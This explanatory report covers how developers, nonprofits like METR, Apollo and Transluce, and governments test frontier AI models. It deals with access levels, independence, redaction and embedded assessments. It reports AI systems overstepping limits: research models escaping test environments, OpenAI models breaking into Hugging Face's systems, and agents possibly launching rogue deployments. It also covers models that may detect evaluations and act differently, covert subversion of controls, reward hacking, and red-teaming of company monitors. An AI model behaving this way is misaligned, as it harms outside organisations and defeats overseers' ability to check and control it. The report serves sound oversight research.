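# How industry, academics and civil society test frontier AI alongside government regulation

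## Who tests frontier AI, and what government regulation adds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which at the end of 2026 include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. The developers that train these models test them before and after release to find out, for instance, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack and how easily a user can get it to break its safety rules. Specialist firms and non-profits, university researchers, campaign groups, journalists and government-created testing institutes also test the models. Some of these outside testers work under contract to the developer, while others use an ordinary paid subscription.

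Most of this outside testing developed without any law requiring it. Developers decided who could test their models and what those testers could see, and in many cases they still do. Governments have since begun to regulate parts of this testing, so voluntary testing now exists alongside compulsory testing.

### Why others cannot rely on a developer's own tests

A developer knows more about its model than any outsider. Its staff chose the training data, can look inside the model while it runs, and have months to test it. The developer is therefore usually best placed to find a fault, though that is not the only consideration in deciding who should test.

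A developer's tests of its own model are hard to rely on, because the developer picks the tests, keeps the records and makes money if the model looks safe. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told a workshop in October 2024 that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. A company can mislead without lying by publishing only the score its model gets with the safety filters on. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that this makes the model look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a way round the filters. Companies also sometimes lie. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) points to the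 tobacco companies, which concealed data on the harm their products did for about fifty years.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that good faith would not solve the problem either. Developers cannot foresee everything the outside world will do with a system, and a launch date puts pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early. As evidence that outsiders help, they cite British and American government institutes, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Several of them work for organisations that could carry out the audits they recommend, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But Anthropic, itself a developer, conceded the central point in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). It called its own testing policy insufficient because such policies rest on decisions that single private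 companies make about themselves.

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting this but adds that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

Developers describe the purpose of outside testing more narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, says it can confirm safety claims, add an independent method and supply missing expertise, "where appropriate". On that view, the developer decides when it needs outside testing. The Forum also says that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. That was a fair description of the field in 2025, but the objection is partly circular, because testers who get little access have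 little chance to build the skill.

### Evaluation, red-teaming, verification and audit

To distinguish the terms, suppose a developer named Ferrant is about to release a model, Ferrant-3. Ferrant claims that the model cannot break into a small firm's computer network without an expert's help, and that its safeguards would stop it from trying.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, an evaluator might give Ferrant-3 fifty practice networks and count how many it breaks into. Evaluations take several forms. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score), studies of how much better people perform with the model than without it, and red-teaming, in which people try to make the system fail or misbehave. A red-teamer might look for a wording that gets Ferrant-3 to attack a network it should leave alone.

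Verification checks whether one specific claim is true. If Ferrant's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests at release, gives a success rate of zero, a verifier asks for the logs and checks whether they match. In an audit, which is broader, someone outside the company uses non-public information to check the company's claims and practices against a stated standard. An auditor might check whether Ferrant's staff followed the firm's own safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold.

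Writers on AI use the word "audit" much more loosely than accountants do. *Audit Cards* applies it to any formal evaluation that an organisation runs. The review *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) requires an independent auditor, systematic use of a standard or certification, and attention to the whole system instead of its parts. Most of the AI audits it covers had no external, independent auditor, and over 66% were concepts or proposals. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. But they counted one outside review of an Anthropic risk report, by the testing organisation METR, as an early example at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can support.

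Who does the testing matters as much as the method. In first-party testing, Ferrant's own employees run the tests. In contracted, or second-party, testing, Ferrant hires a firm and agrees the terms with it. Ferrant neither chooses nor pays a fully independent tester. Companies commonly use "third party" for both hired and independent outsiders, so readers can tell little about a tester's independence from the label alone.

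The rules for evaluators' independence are still open to argument. In September 2026 more than a hundred researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that a developer should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment may depend on the findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the forum's separate, longer standard misses recent employment at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that it cannot address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. That last objection is the hardest to answer with disclosure rules, because an evaluator who needs the developer's permission to do next year's work has a reason to be lenient this year.

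### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

The usual terms for testers' access come from software security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access (a tester sends inputs and reads outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of the model's inner workings) and white-box access (a full view). It adds "outside-the-box" access, to information about how the company developed and deployed the system.

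A tester signs up for the public product as a customer, builds fifty practice networks and asks Ferrant-3 to break into each one. The model refuses 41 times and fails in its nine attempts. The tester now knows what an ordinary user gets from a plain request this week, but not whether the model can break in, because refusal and inability look much alike from outside. The nine failures are also weak evidence of inability. If the model succeeded with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of nine straight failures would be (1 − *p*)⁹, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.28. The model could therefore still succeed in a quarter of its attempts.

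One advantage of tests like this is that evaluators don't need an invitation from the developer to run them. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from a US government agency, distinguishes evaluations that need the developer's collaboration from those that don't. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators still had only the access of ordinary users at the end of 2025.

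Now suppose Ferrant gives the tester access to the model three weeks before launch, through an interface that lets the tester's software send it thousands of requests. This is still black-box access, but it is better partly because a bad result can still change the launch. Ferrant also shows the tester the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. In six of the refusals, the chain of thought shows that Ferrant-3 had identified the network's weak point before it refused. The tester can report that refusals are hiding some ability, though not how much.

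To measure the ability itself, the tester needs what developers call a "helpful-only" model, a version that was never trained to refuse and has the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Ferrant's helpful-only version breaks into 19 of the fifty networks. The first half of the company's claim is therefore false, and the public depends entirely on the second half, the safeguards. One success is enough to prove that a model can do something, but a score of zero would have shown only that this tester, with these prompts and this much time, did not get the model to do it.

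Access to the model's inner workings narrows that gap. With grey-box access, the tester might train Ferrant-3 further on a few hundred worked examples of intrusions and find that its score rises to 27. That score is a better estimate of what a determined attacker could get out of the model if it leaked. The tester could also read the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which gives steadier estimates from fewer tries. White-box access also lets the tester examine and change the numbers inside the model as it processes a request. This access matters more as models get better at recognising tests. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a model which can both deceive and recognise an evaluation could look harmless during the evaluation and behave differently afterwards. The tester might find an internal signal of "this is a test"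 in a dozen of Ferrant-3's failures, suppress it, and find that the model then breaks into four more networks. The evidence that such methods work comes from models whose inner workings anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model.

At the last level, the tester examines the company more than the model, reading Ferrant's internal reports and interviewing its staff. The tester learns that Ferrant's engineers ran the helpful-only version in March and got into 22 networks, but that the system card reported only the result with safeguards on. The tester also learns that employees used the model inside the company for ten weeks before anyone monitored all of its activity. Querying the model could not have revealed either fact. The tester can now judge whether Ferrant was candid and whether its controls work in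 practice. Ferrant may still have withheld a file, a worry that Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem.

Recent incidents strengthen the case for letting outside evaluators see more than the final version of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is moving into this kind of work, but the point about timing rests on the order of events rather than on Apollo's judgement. In September 2026, frontier developers committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, known as embedded assessment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

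How much testers can do at each of these levels also depends on how much time they have. A tester with a few days can run existing tests and catch obvious faults, but has no time to build new tests or repeat those that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. Having more of one resource does not make up for lacking another. For example, a complete set of documents will not expose a hidden behaviour that testers could find only by looking inside the model.

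Developers have real reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design, a leaked account of the safeguards would help attackers, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how between them. The developer's staff also have to supervise evaluators' visits. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing temporary accounts and letting evaluators read sensitive documents on site. Their optimism is reasonable, but they draw mainly on practice in other industries, so these measures are untried for the deepest access.

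### What only a state can do

After the first stage, everything the tester learned about Ferrant-3 depended on Ferrant's consent. A state can order Ferrant to open its model and files without that consent, and can order its competitors to do the same. Including competitors matters because testing takes time and money. Brundage and colleagues argue that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones carry the cost and the public stays exposed to the least responsible. A state can also set a binding standard, so that Ferrant cannot pass by writing itself an easy policy, and punish companies that fail the standard or mislead the tester. Finally, it can decide who is fit to test and withdraw approval from auditors who are careless or too friendly with the companies they test.

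There are arguments for having people outside government do the testing. Governments find it hard to hire and keep people with the right skills, and private bodies can pay more and adapt faster. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, expect outside researchers and users to bring a wider range of subject knowledge, find flaws in new ways and work faster. Using testers outside the state also gives some protection against politically motivated investigations, because it spreads oversight across many bodies. Brundage and colleagues base this case mostly on general features of governments rather than a comparison of results, and their best example of useful outside testing is the work of two government institutes.

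Private testers have failed badly in other fields. The auditors of the energy company Enron missed a continuing fraud, which Anderljung and colleagues attribute partly to the auditors' dependence on Enron's management. Testers outside government are not always seen as neutral either. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some AI evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

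Brundage and colleagues conclude that private bodies should do most of the auditing and governments should oversee them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adopts a finer division from earlier work by Merlin Stein and others. It gives private auditors low-risk, high-volume jobs that involve less sensitive information, such as running standard benchmarks. Governments have to keep some tests under any scheme, because only people with security clearance know what a dangerous answer would look like.

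### Early plans for dividing the work

Governments and companies first agreed how to divide the work of safety testing on 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union, along with ten AI companies and laboratories, agreed the outcomes in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Developers would design and run safety tests. Governments accepted responsibility for the overall framework and an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". Tests should take place before and after deployment, cover national security and serious harm to society, and support public trust. The UK government (2023) presented this as a move away from letting companies alone judge safety.

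The commitments were weak. Governments would "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and no company promised specific access to a specific tester. The participants did not settle what would happen if a model failed, and universities and campaign groups had no named role. The most concrete result was a new body, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), whose first task was to prepare for the next generation of models. Work on the shared methods that the governments had promised went slowly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes formed in November 2024, issued guidance for outside evaluators on automated tests in July 2026, in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

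In the same year, Anderljung and colleagues proposed ASPIRE, a framework named after six requirements for worthwhile outside testing: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to risk, independence, resources and expertise. A searching attitude means that testers try to break the model and don't merely work through a list. Volkswagen had designed cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them, and developers could similarly design a model to pass a fixed benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4 had gone through six months of evaluation before release, and under resources they recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny for frontier models. Practice moved in the opposite direction, and two years later evaluators had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

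Their account of independence has held up better. Drawing on earlier work by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others, they argue that a developer must give up some control over four things: who the testers are and how they earn their money, what they may examine and by what methods, what access they get, and what happens to the results. A developer that keeps full control of any one of these can weaken the testing. For example, it can prevent a test by withholding access, without refusing to be tested.

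Anthropic's proposal of March 2024 left more of the testing to developers. Companies would first run fast, automated tests on their own systems, set to raise too many alarms rather than too few. An alarm would lead to a slower, more thorough examination, probably with human experts. Private firms might do some of the testing for other companies, much as accounting firms audit their clients, and universities might run their own programmes. Governments would carry out a relatively small number of compulsory tests, mainly on national security. Anthropic expected the law to require outside testing before wide deployment, but wanted the mandatory part kept small, partly so that large companies could not use heavy compliance costs to shut out smaller rivals. As a developer, Anthropic had an obvious stake in light rules. Its plan also has a weakness, because the thorough examination happens only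 if the developer's own test raises an alarm. The proposal does call for trusted outsiders to audit companies' testing procedures, which would be some check on a first test that was too easy to pass.

### Four questions for any testing arrangement

These plans differ more over how much control the developer keeps than over whether outsiders should test. Four questions show this difference, and they apply equally to a contract, a campaign group's scorecard or a statute.

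- Who tests? The answer includes who chose the testers, who pays them, and what they stand to lose by giving offence.
- With what access? A finding about the public product supports a different conclusion from one about internal records, and three days support less than twenty.
- Who may publish? Developers often influence the timing and publication of tests that use non-public information. Some hold a redaction right, the right to remove such information from an evaluator's report before anyone else reads it.
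- Who can make the company act? If Ferrant reads that its model broke into 19 networks and launches on schedule anyway, the outcome depends on whether a regulator, a court or a large customer can stop it, or only its own board.

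## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested frontier models over the internet. That year a few began working in developers' offices, where they could use unreleased models, read internal records and question staff. Each evaluator had to negotiate what it could see and publish, so what the public learns depends largely on those agreements.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, did most of the early work. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI risk, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and free tokens, the units of text that companies charge for. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised around $71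 million in funding commitments, according to its *Updates*.

METR depends more on the companies' permission than on their money. Twelve of the fifteen evaluation reports it lists involved a partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

### METR's pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR examined the AI agents that four participating developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, were using inside their own companies. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human knowing or agreeing. It published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

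Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models and read the raw chain of thought. Each also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast AI was progressing. METR added its own tests of public models and material from published documents. It then assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do harm.

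METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report on all four. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR sent them a draft of the public report a week before publication, to notify them rather than to seek approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. It concluded that the agents of that period could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Because METR assessed companies rather than a particular model, it can repeat the exercise without waiting for a model launch. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

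None of the four companies could veto the public report. This was an improvement, because earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. But METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and the terms it disclosed were weak in several ways.

Any company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its own information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined, disliked its private report and left. The four that stayed could also have left if METR had found something worse, so their staying is weak evidence of how they would handle a severely damaging report.

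The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the companies removed some interesting supporting detail without a note. METR admitted that it set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions because it relies on good working relationships with the companies. It said it also sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

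Dropping a weak claim is ordinary good practice, but avoiding comparisons is harder to defend, because a customer or a legislator would most want to know which of the four companies had the poorest controls. METR stands by its conclusions, and it was open about the terms, so readers can at least judge how much to trust those conclusions.

### The first assessments on site

Some questions are hard to answer from outside an AI company, such as whether it can control its internal agents. That depends on the agents' permissions, what the company monitors and who responds to an alarm, all of which change as the company updates its systems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that a developer could build a copy of its systems for a remote tester, but the tester would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original.

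The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems reportedly took place in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several previously unknown faults. An Anthropic employee had proposed the work.

OpenAI's first embedded assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when its models broke into Hugging Face's production systems during internal testing. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. Working on site let the investigators ask how OpenAI had put its datasets together, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved limited.

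But Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They could read what the model had done but not test what it would do in slightly different circumstances. They also had so much material that they handed a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The findings are better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, but six days with the records is far less than a full investigation.

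METR and Redwood later returned. According to METR, one employee from each spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and METR published the results on 22 October.

### The September pledges and the agreements that followed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He saw them as key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

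Charnock and colleagues use "employee-like" access to mean the access of staff who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers, who work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend. Without that definition the term would be ambiguous, since few people at a large company can see everything. The standard is demanding because these staff can usually ask a colleague a question without first getting permission.

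Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face. It argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to read that material and tell the public what they conclude.

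By then METR had been at Anthropic for two months. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Under the terms set out in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the findings, and METR could say whether the redactions mattered.

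OpenAI named four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for signs that models subvert their developers' controls during training, testing and internal use, and will ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail.

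METR's assignment is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR would set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, according to passages of the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

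Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will instead help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an outside team that mainly helps a company fix its product is closer to a supplier than to a public check on the company.

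The terms of three of these arrangements compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would catch it | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Duration | Eleven weeks, August to October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
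| People | About two and a half full-time | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | METR's conclusions, with a table of evidence it could and could not discuss | Two reports, which will list questions Apollo could not assess | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove any non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
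| Staff interviews | About fifteen | Staff on an approved list; Apollo must bring in OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else who approaches it | No interview terms announced |

OpenAI's agreements do not yet meet Altman's pledge. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Von Arx said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

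OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. The lack of standards is a good reason to begin with a pilot, but a weaker reason to make evaluators consult the company before talking to an employee who approaches them. That requirement is most likely to put off employees who are worried about management's conduct. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody had forced it to. But he notes that the company presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of pledges that AI companies signed, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

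Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning, and no document records it. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report the engineer's claim. It can still use the conversation as a lead. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company the most control over facts that only its employees know.

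Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. Embedded assessment is valuable largely because some risks arise before release, so this restriction keeps some of the most useful findings from the public. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can appeal to the committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

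### How far AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the most comprehensive work to come from embedded access so far. It covers AI research and development that AI helps carry out. If better models help a company build still better ones, capabilities could improve faster than the company can test them or design safeguards.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view.

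The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate also depends on the method. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

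METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In the example above, the yearly gain rose by 9 points, so on the simplest reading AI would explain about 7 of them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from speeding up further, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation would put AI systems that fully automate their own improvement less than a year away. METR's figures don't establish that, because they measure how fast scores have risen so far, with a wide margin of error, and the trend may not continue.

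Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since an explanation of how Anthropic's research sped up would also help competitors speed up theirs. But the same reason would apply to almost any strong evidence on this question, so the public versions of later reports will probably leave out much of it too.

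Readers can still learn a good deal from the unredacted material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, so the redactions hide only the support for them. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so a regulator or journalist could ask for specific missing items. This is better than the spring pilot, where METR mentioned redactions only if they were highly relevant. The range of estimates is also useful, because even the lowest figure, 1.1, implies some acceleration.

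Readers cannot check how METR weighed the hidden evidence. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Another competent evaluator might have drawn a different conclusion from the same files.

The access also corrected the public record on one point. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version, the company put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

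On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording may have been accurate, but it hid how borderline the company considered the judgement. Outsiders learned this only because METR had read the private version, and this disclosure is the clearest benefit of deep access so far.

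### Seven choices in designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research centre GovAI, set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before they begin. They focus on risks from developers' internal use of AI and draw on inspections in banking, nuclear power and other industries.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents may do; model alignment | All three as a minimum, with wider coverage later |
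| How do they gather information? | Technical systems; staff; documents | All three, on a par with staff who do similar work; the developer gives reasons for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed term; a flexible term; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they investigate? | When the developer chooses; at intervals; after an event; unannounced | Throughout, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
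| What terms apply? | Access; security; independence; legal protection | Agree all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; a statement that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; government | A named senior employee, then the board; later also government, if other routes fail |

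Developers could redact sensitive information, within narrow limits. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish a plan listing the recommendations it meant to adopt, and report on its progress.

The 2026 agreements meet only part of this advice. Transluce's right to take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee matches the advice on escalation, but OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Apollo's and Transluce's agreements also have fixed terms. The agreements fall furthest short on duration, because a developer can change its models, monitoring and permissions in the week after a six-week review ends, which would leave the report out of date.

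Developers worry that evaluators working on site will learn trade secrets, including by overhearing conversations. Charnock and colleagues answer that being on site can make deep access safer. Remote testers need login details that work over the internet, which a thief could use. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and, separately, probed its infrastructure, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. On-site evaluators can instead use company devices in a locked room and have their notes checked before they leave.

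Because evaluators will remember what they learn at a developer, Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before evaluators can join a competitor. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. An evaluator bound by such a rule might pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

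Legal risk is harder to remove. After a security consultant investigated a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to produce the consultant's report. A developer that invites evaluators in may likewise create evidence that others can use against it, which it could avoid by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues say that developers will largely have to accept this risk, because the point of an assessment is to reveal problems. But they also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause would defeat much of the assessment's purpose, because a developer would be most tempted to use it when the findings were worst.

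### Whether evaluators can be independent of their hosts

Evaluators and developers come from the same small professional world. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI risk, recommended grants of about $1.5 million to the Alignment Research Center, which METR later split from. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister.

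People also move between evaluators and AI developers. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research and later worked on alignment at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang worked at OpenAI, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and then returned to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. These moves are not improper, and few people have the skills for this work. But an evaluator who may later want a job at a developer has a reason to avoid antagonizing it.

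Formal rules deal with only some of these ties. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would cover a developer that owned its evaluator, but can do little about a friendship or an evaluator's hope of a job at the developer. OpenAI says its protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Transluce will use the Forum's AEF-1 standard to document the conditions under which it worked.

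An evaluator's publications are better evidence of its independence than its staff's personal connections. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It criticised the size, wording and interpretation of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on, and said Anthropic had overlooked ways research might speed up. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR staff much deeper access, and METR then criticised the August report too.

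An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would probably have published neither criticism. Still, METR agreed in November that the risk was low. No embedded evaluator has publicly told a developer that it should stop training a model, so nobody knows whether one would, or whether it would keep its access if it did.

Evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill is the more serious weakness, and METR has acknowledged it. A developer can put pressure on an evaluator without threatening it, by approving access slowly, offering a shorter visit next time or choosing another evaluator. Publicity gives evaluators some protection. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and Apollo Research treats its right to explain its conditions and limits as essential. The September pledges also help, because a company will look bad if it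 withdraws access it promised publicly. But the company risks only its reputation, and OpenAI launched its programme on narrower terms than Altman had promised even though critics were bound to notice.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The three then wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies, and their account does not support the claim that OpenAI dismissed all three for talking to METR.

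Korbak and colleagues write that Korbak made every effort to follow company policies on outside contact, which OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Balesni had been working with outsiders on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. They say he kept his managers informed and took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which she had been given access to for recruiting. She had asked for that access to be removed, then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. The three deny being the source of a leak to The Information about new model designs. They also reject a rumour about a memo written for the board, which they say nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

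A developer has good reason to control what its staff tell outsiders during a security investigation, and a leak of its plans would harm it. If OpenAI believed that employees had shared confidential material without permission, it could regard dismissing them as ordinary discipline rather than an attack on outside scrutiny. The letter comes from people with an obvious interest in how others see the dispute, and it does not establish why OpenAI acted.

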